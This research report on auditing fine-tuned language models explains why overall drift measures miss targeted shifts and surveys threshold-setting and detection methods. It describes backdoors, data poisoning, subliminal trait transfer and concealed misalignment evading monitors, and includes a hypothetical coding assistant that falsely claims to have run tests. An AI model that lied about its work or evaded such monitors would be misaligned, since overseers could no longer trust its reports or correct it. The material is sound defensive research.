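How easily a narrow model becomes general again may depend on the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which a few aligned examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost at once. Much of this effect came from a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning the same, they could again misalign and realign the models repeatedly. The reversion that Soligo, Turner and colleagues saw might also be faster or slower with other data. Either way, a low KL on broad prompts applies only to the checkpoint measured, so the developer should measure it again after any further training.

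## Targeted shifts that overall measures miss

A model can become harmful on one topic while its drift on other prompts stays low, as the experiments with KL penalties showed. In general, an overall drift measure can miss a targeted shift for four reasons:

- The shift appears on very few prompts, so it hardly affects the average.
- It changes very few tokens in each answer, perhaps only a "yes" or a "no".
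- It is small compared with the drift that any fine-tuning produces.
- The test set contains none of the prompts on which it appears.

These problems need different remedies, and testing more prompts solves only some of them.

### A change on one prompt in a thousand

Suppose fine-tuning makes a model recommend reckless borrowing to users who mention a payday loan. On those prompts, the share of reckless answers rises from 1% to 100%, and nothing else changes. If one prompt in 1,000 mentions a payday loan, a service that answers a million prompts a day will give about 990 more reckless answers daily.

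The smallest KL that allows this change is ln(1 / 0.01), or 4.6 nats per response, on the affected prompts. Averaged over all prompts, it is only 0.0046 nats. The KL bound still holds, because that average allows a trait's average rate to change by up to 4.8 percentage points, and here the rate rises by only 0.1 points.

A rise of 0.0046 nats is also very hard to detect in an average. If the KL varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, as it might after a very light fine-tune, the developer needs about 47,000 prompts to reduce the standard error to half the rise. With a standard deviation of 12 nats, the developer needs about 27 million. Even then, the developer would have to know what the average would have been without the shift.

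The maximum over prompts can do much better. The table shows invented but plausible values for a lightly fine-tuned model tested on 500 prompts.

| Statistic (nats per response) | No payday-loan prompt in the set | One payday-loan prompt in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 99th percentile | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Maximum | 3.0 | 5.1 |

The 99th percentile stays the same because one prompt is only 0.2% of the set. A percentile responds clearly to a rare shift only if the shift affects a larger share of the prompts than the share above that percentile, which is 1% for the 99th. A developer looking for rarer shifts needs a higher percentile, but with 500 prompts only about five lie above the 99th, so there are few higher percentiles to choose from.

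The maximum has its own weaknesses. After a heavier fine-tune, in which ordinary answers reach 20 or 30 nats, an extra 4.6 nats on one prompt wouldn't stand out. Long answers tend to have a larger per-response KL, so the highest value may come from the longest answer. The maximum also tends to rise as the developer adds prompts, even for the same model, so it is only comparable between models tested on the same prompts.

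### When no test prompt triggers the change

A random set of 500 prompts has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of containing no payday-loan prompt. If it contains none, the mean, percentiles and maximum are the same as they would have been without the shift, and no other summary of those results can reveal it. The next table gives the chance of missing every affected prompt for sets of different sizes.

| Random prompts tested | Shift on 1 prompt in 100 | Shift on 1 in 1,000 | Shift on 1 in 10,000 |
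|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 3,000 | almost 0 | 5% | 74% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | under 0.01% | 37% |

If fine-tuning shifts a model's behavior on one in 1,000 prompts, a developer needs about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected prompt. In general, the number needed is about three divided by the share of prompts affected.

A sample that includes a prompt about payday loans may still miss the trait if it appears only some of the time. If the reckless advice appears in 30% of answers about payday loans, a developer who samples one answer to each of 500 prompts has a 14% chance of seeing it. Computing the exact next-token KL helps if the two models already differ at the first few words, because the difference then shows up whichever answer the model gives.

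All these figures assume that the prompts are a random sample of what users send. A list that a developer writes may leave out whole kinds of prompt, and adding more of the kinds it already has doesn't help. For example, ten thousand single questions in English can't test how a model behaves in Welsh or in the twentieth turn of an argument. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which some defences against emergent misalignment only hid it, leaving models that passed standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained a particular trigger. A deliberately concealed change would be harder still to find, and an average drift figure offers little protection against it.

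Weight distance needs no prompts, but it can't separate a change in advice about payday loans from everything else the model learned.

### One decisive word

Suppose a coding assistant sends its work without running the tests, and the user asks whether it ran them. The starting model begins its reply with "No" 95% of the time and "Yes" 5% of the time, then lists the files it changed. Fine-tuning swaps the two probabilities and leaves the list unchanged.

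The model used to usually tell the truth and now usually lies, and the only difference is in one token. The KL at that token is 0.9 × ln 19, or 2.65 nats. A second model that is as honest as before but words everything slightly differently could drift further, since a KL of 0.02 at each of 200 tokens adds up to 4.0 nats.

The largest value at any single token ranks the two models correctly, at 2.65 nats for the dishonest model and 0.02 for the other. Using the largest value instead of the average matters even more for models that reason at length. If the dishonest model's reply follows 20,000 tokens of unchanged reasoning, the per-token average falls to 0.00013 nats, while the largest value is still 2.65.

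However, a large KL at one token doesn't show that the change matters. If the starting model begins 95% of its replies with "Sure" and 5% with "Certainly", and fine-tuning swaps those probabilities, the KL is again 2.65 nats. Someone has to read the two words in context to tell whether the model is now lying or just opening its replies with a different word.

Representation measures have a similar problem. Averaging activations over the whole answer dilutes a difference at one token. Recording them at the last token of the prompt works better if the decisive word comes first in the answer, because the model is about to generate that word, but this may miss a difference that arises halfway through the answer.

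### A shift smaller than ordinary variation

A trait can also change on every prompt without standing out in an overall measure. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on harmless data with three random seeds, and the resulting models have KLs of 38, 40 and 42 nats per response. A fourth model, trained on similar data that includes some flattery, has a KL of 41. Its rate of flattering answers has risen from 1% to 20% across all prompts, but a rise that size can take as little as 0.43 nats, which is less than the differences between seeds.

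The fourth model falls well within the range of the harmless ones. Testing more prompts would make each of the four figures more precise, but it wouldn't reduce the differences between training runs. Taking the maximum over prompts or tokens doesn't help either, because no single one has to change much more than the others. A measure along a flattery direction might detect the shift, but someone would have to think of testing for flattery first.

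### How uneven real shifts are

Two studies of large numbers of fine-tuned models suggest that fine-tuning often doesn't change all of a model's behaviours together, which makes targeted shifts more of a concern.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, examined 213 fine-tunes published on Hugging Face, 121 of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma-3-12B. They gave each fine-tune and its starting model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud, privacy violations and cyberattacks. Another language model scored each answer from 1 (complete refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

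In many categories, the fine-tuned models were more compliant on average than their starting models. The increases for Qwen were relatively large for disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud, but both families became safer on average on copyright infringement. In many categories, the standard deviation across models was larger than the average shift. For example, if the average shift were +0.2, the standard deviation were 0.4, and the shifts were normally distributed, about 31% of the models would have become safer even though the average got worse.

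Some of this variation is probably noise, because political persuasion has only 20 requests and child exploitation 25, compared with 327 for violence. The models are also not a random sample of ordinary fine-tunes. Seventeen of the Qwen models are checkpoints from a single research group. Judging by their names, several others were trained on refusals and one Gemma model was trained on insecure code. The variation across models doesn't directly show how uneven the changes are within one model, though the opposite movement on copyright suggests that they are uneven.

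Yoshida and colleagues don't compare these shifts with KL or weight distance, but another part of their study is relevant to whether internal changes reveal an unlisted trait. They trained an "introspection adapter", a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its behaviour has changed. Their version receives the activation changes from fine-tuning as a separate input. They trained it on nine of the categories and tested it on unseen fine-tunes from the other four.

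The adapter had to state whether each model had become safer, riskier or neither. In categories it hadn't trained on, it was right 56% of the time for Qwen and 52% for Gemma, compared with 48% and 51% for always giving the most common answer from the training data. On new fine-tunes in the nine categories it had trained on, it was right 73% and 61% of the time, compared with 65% and 54%. The adapter had trouble identifying shifts in unfamiliar categories even with many labelled examples and detailed information about the internal change, which is much more information than a single drift figure contains.

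In the second study, the EMERGE benchmark, Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with the same overall rate of misaligned answers to the eight open-ended questions, then compared each pair's scores on the eight specific behaviours. In the median pair, the largest difference on any one behaviour was 0.28, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible shift. When they tested one fine-tune on different random selections of items, the equivalent figure was 0.07. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

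The overall rate still tracked the average shift across the eight behaviours, with a rank correlation of 0.84, and pairs with the same rate had a median difference of only 0.04 in that average. Such pairs can still differ much more on a single behaviour because averaging dilutes a change in one behaviour, as it did in Kaplan's preliminary run. Here, a difference of 0.28 on one behaviour changes the average of the eight by only 0.035.

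Gemma-4-31B has an uneven profile. Its average shift was 0.079, the second lowest of the eight models, but its shift on deception was 0.425. None of the other seven behaviours exceeded 0.07. Because the model already failed about 70% of the deception items before fine-tuning, its failure rate rose by only about 12 percentage points, though that is still substantial.

The profiles differed most among the 86 of 104 fine-tunes with low or moderate overall rates. They looked more alike at the highest rates, perhaps because most behaviours had less room to differ. A single score was therefore least informative for the models that appeared only mildly affected, where a developer would most need a backstop.

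Both studies measured behaviour, not internal drift, so they show that character often changes unevenly but not how large the KL or weight distance was when it did.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from training data that has no apparent connection to the trait. For example, in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, number sequences passed misalignment from one model to another. Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025.

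Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure for subliminal learning experiments. Researchers use a system prompt to tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" on the rest, without the prompt about cats. The student normally starts from the same model as the teacher. After fine-tuning, it may choose cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

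Both a trait panel and an average drift measure could easily miss a trait such as a preference for one animal, because it shows up on few prompts and perhaps only in certain settings. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, then asked it about animals under different system prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned wolves, which was 8.9% before training.

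| System prompt during training | Tested with Qwen's default prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default (LoRA rank 32) | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT (LoRA rank 8) | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The default prompt tells the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, and the other replaces those names with ChatGPT and OpenAI. A developer who tested the second model with Qwen's default prompt would have concluded that it had become less likely to mention wolves, even though it mentioned them almost every time under the ChatGPT prompt. If the starting rate was also 8.9% under the ChatGPT prompt, the change required at least 2.3 nats per response on those questions, but none on any others.

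The effect also depended on very few tokens. When Nief and colleagues applied the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the effect returned for cats and eagles. When they applied it everywhere else, the effect largely disappeared. A developer who measured activations without the system prompt could therefore miss the most important part of the change.

The training data shows a similar concentration. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), earlier work found that a teacher's trait passes mainly through "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. The paper measured how much more or less likely each token became when the teacher had the trait. In an average sequence, the five most affected tokens accounted for 67% of the total difference when the trait was a preference for owls, and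 71% when it was giving malicious answers.

Another result from Nief and colleagues suggests why weight distance might not help. The update to a weight matrix can be split into components whose squared sizes add up to the square of the norm. At LoRA ranks below 64, the largest component alone produced most of the trait, but the next ones were not much smaller. If a rank-8 update had eight equal components, removing the one that carried the trait would reduce the norm by only about 6%.

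Subliminal learning may not be common in practice. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared under full fine-tuning and was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, though the exact ranks varied by animal. They consider it a fragile and unreliable way to pass on traits. But it also appeared in the original experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's API, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

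No known study reports the KL, CKA or weight distance of subliminally trained students together with the strength of the trait. The closest work concerns the direction of the change rather than its size. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) computes the average difference between the student's activations and those of its starting model. The length of that difference would give the size of the mean activation shift, but the paper uses the difference to examine what the student has learned. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compares the student's activation change with the direction of the teacher's trait and finds that the two became steadily more aligned during training. Students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers stayed at an alignment of about 0.1.

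Indirect evidence suggests that KL is involved. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, added a KL penalty that was strongest during the first third of training and then faded to zero. They measured the probability, averaged over training, that a student would begin its answer with the teacher's favourite animal. Across five models trained on number sequences, the penalty cut the average rise in this probability from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. In students trained on worked maths solutions, it cut the rise from 3.3 points to 0.9, and their maths scores improved almost as much as without the penalty.

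They also tried constant penalties of different strengths on the maths students. As they weakened the penalty, the trait kept growing after the maths scores had nearly stopped improving, so in this setting students with more freedom to drift did have more of the trait. But a penalty applied only at the end of training was much less effective at removing the trait. If the late penalty still pulled the model back towards its starting point, a student with a late penalty could finish with more of the trait but less overall drift than one with an early penalty.

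Yanagisawa and colleagues trained control students on a neutral teacher's data with the same settings, so a direct test would be fairly simple. Someone could measure the KL divergence of both groups of students on a broad set of prompts that never mention animals, then on questions about animals. If the groups differed only on the animal questions, that would confirm that an overall measure misses this kind of trait unless the developer happens to ask about it.

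## Setting an alarm threshold and following up an alarm

An overall drift measure misses many targeted shifts, but a developer can use it as an alarm for broader ones. The developer needs a threshold based on models trained in much the same way as the one under test, and a plan for what to do when a model exceeds it. Separate experiments support the steps in the procedure below, but nobody appears to have tested the procedure as a whole.

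### Comparing the starting model with itself

The developer first runs the whole measurement comparing the starting model with itself. KL, activation shift and weight distance should be zero, and CKA should be 1. Small differences can remain because rounding may vary with how the prompts are grouped or which hardware is used. A difference well above rounding error usually points to a mistake, such as a different prompt template or the wrong checkpoint.

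Comparing a model with itself doesn't reveal sampling error, because the log-ratio is zero for every answer the developer might sample. To measure sampling error, the developer can take one harmless fine-tune, sample two sets of answers to the same prompts, and compare the KL values from the two sets.

A threshold set just above the noise from rounding and sampling would be useless, because almost any fine-tuning would set off the alarm.

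### Benign reference runs

To find out how much drift is ordinary, the developer fine-tunes the starting model on harmless data several times. These runs should match the model under test in training method, number of examples, number of steps, learning rate, task and answer format, as well as rank and scaling factor if it uses LoRA. The matched control by Nghiem and colleagues is a good example because it used safe answers to the same extreme sports prompts as the dangerous answers.

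The reference runs should cover several harmless datasets as well as several seeds. Runs on a single dataset may end up close together, so a threshold based only on them could flag harmless models trained on other data.

Every reference run should also go through the trait panel, since even harmless data can weaken refusals, as training on correct medical advice did in Kaplan's model.

### From reference runs to a threshold

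Suppose five reference runs have KLs of 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44 nats per response. Their mean is 40 and their standard deviation is 3.2. A developer who accepts false alarms on 2% of harmless models might add 2.05 standard deviations, the usual figure for a normal distribution, and set the threshold at 46.5. But five runs give only a rough estimate of the mean and spread, and this rule would flag about 7% of harmless models on average. The formula that allows for the small number of runs, n, is:

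threshold = mean + t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/n)

Here t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For five runs and a 2% false-alarm rate, t is 3.00 and the threshold is 50.4.

The formula assumes that drift values follow a normal distribution. A simpler rule avoids that assumption by flagging any model that drifts further than every reference run. If the new model is harmless and was trained under the same conditions as the n reference runs, its drift is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 / (n + 1). With five runs that is one in six, and lowering it to 2% takes 49 runs. This is a lot of training for one model, but a company that often fine-tunes in the same way can reuse the runs.

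Benign runs control only the false-alarm rate. Estimating the miss rate requires models that have changed in a known way, and even then a single drift score may not distinguish more harmful changes from less harmful ones. Nghiem and colleagues found two Llama runs with almost the same drift along the main axis of the seven-trait space, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%, so no threshold on that measure could separate them.

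### Scoring the model and reading the prompts

The developer then scores the new model with the same prompts and software. Adding more alarms also produces more false alarms. If ten topics each have a separate alarm with a 2% false-alarm rate, the chance that a harmless model sets off at least one could be as high as 20%.

Scoring checkpoints during training helps, although drift gives little advance notice of misalignment. Across 24 runs, the seven-trait monitor of Nghiem and colleagues went off before the misaligned share passed 6% in 4 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in 4. All five of its false alarms came from runs that later became misaligned, so an early alarm that testing doesn't confirm is still a reason to test later checkpoints.

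When the alarm goes off, the developer looks for the prompts whose KL most exceeds their average in the reference runs. Suppose a request for a long story has a KL of 60 nats in the new model and averages 58 in the reference runs, while a question about loans has a KL of 9 and averages 2. The loan question deserves attention first because its excess is 7 nats, compared with 2 for the story. A reviewer should read both models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, then look at the tokens where the models diverged most.

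A large excess on one prompt is only a lead, because with 500 prompts and five reference runs, a harmless sixth run would exceed all five on about 83 prompts by chance.

### Why thresholds do not carry over

A threshold set on one model can be meaningless on another. In the models that Nghiem and colleagues studied, average activations differed in length by a factor of about 80, so a shift that is large for one model could be trivial for another. Dividing by the starting model's activation length corrects for scale, but models also differ in how far harmless training moves them. The seven-trait monitor included this correction and still failed on Qwen 2.5 14B.

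Switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning causes a similar problem, because drift reaches its plateau much sooner. The seven-trait monitor still ranked fully fine-tuned checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93, but with the threshold set on LoRA runs, it missed about 22% of the misaligned ones, compared with about 2% under LoRA. A developer who changes the model, the training method or the length of training therefore needs new reference runs.

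### Alarm counts for 1,000 fine-tunes

Suppose a company checks 1,000 fine-tunes, and 50 of them have changed harmfully. The table applies the error rates measured for two of the drift measures to this example.

| | Mean activation shift | LoRA norm, whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 24% | 50.2% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 16.7% |
| Harmful changes caught | 38 | 25 |
| Harmful changes missed | 12 | 25 |
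| False alarms | 19 | 159 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 14% |

The company investigates 57 models if it uses mean activation shift, and finds a harmful change in two out of three. If it uses the LoRA norm, it investigates 184 models and finds a harmful change in about one in seven.

These shares depend heavily on how common harmful changes are. If only 5 of the 1,000 models had changed harmfully, mean activation shift would catch about 4 and raise about 20 false alarms. An alarm therefore justifies delaying a release and testing the model further, but doesn't show that the model has become harmful.

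The lack of an alarm doesn't show that a model is safe either. Before the check, each model has a 5% chance of being harmful. If it passes, that chance falls to 1.3% when the check uses mean activation shift and 3.1% when it uses the LoRA norm.

The error rates come from tests on checkpoints taken during training, not on separate finished models. They also depend on regressors that Nghiem and colleagues fitted to labelled harmful and harmless runs, so a threshold based on benign runs alone could perform quite differently. Even in their own setting, the 95% intervals for mean activation shift run from 6 to 19 missed models and from 4 to 44 false alarms. Unusually long training could produce many more false alarms. An uncorrected drift alarm flagged about 69% of checkpoints in the long Alpaca runs, and at that rate the company would have about 655 false alarms.

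### What the alarm adds to a trait panel

A company that already uses a trait panel needs to know how many of the panel's misses the alarm would catch. The alarm's overall miss rate isn't enough to work this out. If the panel misses 10 of the 50 harmful changes and an alarm based on mean activation shift misses 12, the alarm could catch all, some or none of the panel's 10 misses.

| Overlap between the misses | Extra changes the alarm catches | Changes both checks miss |
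|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| As expected by chance | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Complete | 0 | 10 |

The alarm is equally accurate in all three cases, but in the last one it adds nothing except false alarms.

The two checks probably overlap a good deal, because a change that appears on few prompts is hard for both to find, especially if they use similar prompts. The 24% miss rate also comes from models whose misalignment showed up in answers to general questions, and a decent panel would probably have caught those models anyway. But a broad change in a trait that nobody listed could set off the alarm without changing the panel's results.

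A developer can estimate how much the alarm adds to the trait panel by leaving out one trait at a time. For sycophancy, the developer trains several models to be sycophantic, removes the sycophancy test from the panel, and counts how many of the models that pass the remaining tests would set off the alarm. The developer then repeats this for other traits. The estimate assumes that unlisted traits behave like the listed ones.

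### Drift by task

Several published methods also work without naming a trait in advance, but give the developer more information than a single number. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares the two models task by task to find poisoned training data. An attacker poisons the data by adding examples that make a model insert certain content, such as the name of a country, whenever it performs one particular task.

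The method needs text and next-token probabilities from both models, and a list of candidate tasks. The five most likely tokens at each position are enough, so it can work through some APIs. Sun and colleagues used 141 tasks with up to 30 prompts each. The method has three steps:

1. The starting model writes up to 64 tokens in reply to each prompt, and both models score that text.
2. The auditor averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.
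3. For those tasks, the auditor samples 90 answers from each model and searches for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and none of the starting model's.

Sun and colleagues trained 108 versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. When they ranked 141 tasks by how much training had changed them, the poisoned task was in the top three for 73 versions but first for only 12, because harmless training had changed other tasks more. The full method, which runs a phrase search on the top three tasks, identified the poisoned task in 56 versions, including 45 of the 53 in which the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers. It wrongly flagged 1 of 30 clean models. Running the phrase search on all 141 tasks wrongly flagged 21 of the 30.

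They also tested whether reference runs help. When they compared attention outputs with those of the starting model alone, the poisoned task ranked among the top three for only 29 of 108 versions. When they subtracted the average change in clean fine-tuned models, it ranked among the top three for all 108. This supports judging drift against reference runs. But the corrected measure also ranked each of the three poisoned tasks first in a clean model trained on that task with harmless answers, so it showed where a model had learned something without distinguishing harmful from harmless learning.

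The method depends on having the poisoned task on its list. When the researchers removed that task, 100 of the 108 poisoned models passed as clean. Varied harmless training can also hide the poisoning. When the training data included 40 or 100 harmless tasks instead of 20, the poisoned task dropped out of the top three in most of the 12 models they retrained. The phrase search relies on repetition, so it would probably miss a model that flatters each user in different words.

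### Tokens that became more likely

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) lists the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, using ordinary web text instead of prompts about a suspected trait. The method requires logits, the scores a model gives to every token before converting them into probabilities, from both the original and fine-tuned models.

By default, it uses the first 30 token positions of 1,000 passages. At each of these 30,000 positions, it subtracts the starting model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and records the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then returns the 100 tokens recorded most often.

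Ranking tokens by logit increase is the same as ranking them by the ratio of new to old probability. A token that goes from one in a billion to one in a million therefore ranks above one that goes from 10% to 50%. The rarer token adds almost nothing to KL and may never appear in an answer, but it can still reveal what the training was about.

Kocher and colleagues applied the method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI grading systems reward, and to conceal them. The method's list included tokens related to about a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched a belief that graders prefer recipes containing it. Listing related words is a useful advantage over an average KL, and it doesn't require prompts on the relevant topic. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences, the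 list included "cats", "kitten" and "furry" without any prompts about animals.

The beliefs that show up still depend on the reference text. A belief that graders favour colour words in Spanish answers showed up when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, and a belief about writing probabilities as odds showed up with maths problems. A token also identifies only the topic of a belief. "JavaScript" was on the list because the model believed that graders penalise semicolons in JavaScript code, which nobody could have guessed from the token alone. The researchers knew all 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them, and an auditor who didn't would have found the list much harder to interpret.

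The method also lists 100 tokens for a harmless fine-tune, so a developer should run it on the benign reference runs and set aside the tokens that also appear there. Kocher and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation was limited and recommend the method as a first pass.

### Main directions of the weight change

Weight distance reduces all the changes in the weights to a single number. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) instead keep the main directions of the change. They use singular value decomposition, which splits the change to a matrix into components ordered by size. Each component affects the activations along one direction. They take the 20 largest components from each of two matrices per layer, which gives 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers.

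To find out what these directions do, they run the fine-tuned model on a large collection of ordinary conversations, the calibration text. For each direction, they record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between it and the activations. A developer can then use the directions in two ways:

- Before release, the developer reads the conversations with the most extreme values, which may show what the model learned.
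- After release, the developer flags any new conversation that falls outside the recorded range.

With t directions and n conversations, the probability that an ordinary new conversation falls outside the range is at most about 2t / n. The reasoning is the same as for the highest reference run, except that every direction has a lowest value as well as a highest. For 1,280 directions and a million conversations, the limit is about 0.26%.

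Zhong and Raghunathan tested the flagging method on models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine setups, it flagged at least 93% of the triggered answers and fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. In the ninth it flagged 67%, which they attribute to trigger words such as "OpenAI" already being common in the calibration text.

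Reading the extreme conversations before release has the opposite requirement. It reveals only behaviour that the calibration text brings out, so the developer will find nothing if no conversation contains the trigger. The method can also miss topics that were common in training. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the fine-tuning data for OLMo 7B, an open model, but none of the directions appeared to concern politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political data may not have changed the model's behaviour much.

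### Proposing and testing side effects

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use language models to describe in words how two models differ, and then test each description. They start with a large bank of prompts grouped by topic and collect answers from both models. For each topic, the procedure is:

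1. Split the prompts into two sets, one for proposing a difference and one for testing it.
2. Show a language model 20 pairs of answers from the first set and ask it to describe how the two models differ.
3. Give another language model that description and single answers from the second set, without saying which model wrote them, and ask it to score how well each answer fits either model.
4. Keep the description if the scores separate the two models better than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

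The correction is meant to keep false discoveries to 5% of the descriptions that pass. Proposing and testing a description costs about $0.09, or about $12 for a bank of 135 topics.

To check the method, Pope and colleagues used a system prompt to give a model one of 36 personas, then looked for the persona using prompts about other traits. They did this four times for each persona, and every time at least one description identified it.

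They also examined a version of Llama 3 8B whose weights had been edited directly, instead of by fine-tuning, to change ten facts. Its scores on a fixed set of yes-or-no persona questions hardly moved. But the descriptions that passed the test included a greater willingness to justify harm or deception, and a tendency to drift into topics such as Albania and the USSR, probably because some of the edited facts concerned Albania. A backstop should find changes like these, though the differences were modest. On prompts about persona traits, an average of 41 of the 135 descriptions passed, with considerable variation between runs. Their average AUROC on single answers was 0.63.

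A description that passes may still be wrong in some details, because it often combines several differences and the test shows only that the whole description helps to tell the models apart. The method also finds only differences that appear in the models' answers to the prompt bank. When Pope and colleagues compared a model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 descriptions from the persona prompts passed, but with prompts asking the model to complete sentences from Wikipedia, about 10 of 50 did. The method can also miss rare failures because it samples typical answers.

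### From a finding to a panel item

The developer should first reduce any finding, whatever its source, to one trait that a judge can score, such as "justifies deception when it brings an advantage". A description that also mentions tone and Albania covers too much to score as one trait. The developer then writes new prompts and a rubric, and checks the judge's scores against those of human readers.

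The new prompts are important because the original ones stood out partly by chance, so retesting on them would probably exaggerate the change. They should also cover the conditions under which the trait appeared, such as a particular system prompt or reasoning mode. A rise from 5% to 15% is nearly five times the standard error with 400 prompts but about 2.4 times with 100, so the result is less certain with the smaller set.

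Next, the developer runs the test twice on the starting model to measure the test's noise, then runs it on the benign reference runs and the flagged model. If the reference runs show the same rise, ordinary fine-tuning probably caused it, but the trait may still be worth tracking.

The comparison should include the starting model, as an emoji test by Zhong and Raghunathan shows. They found 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B that seemed to concern emoji, then gave three chat models 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. This confirms that Qwen uses more emoji than the other two, but they didn't report the same test on the model Qwen was fine-tuned from. A panel item would need that model's score to show whether fine-tuning had introduced the habit, and running the test on earlier versions could show when it began.
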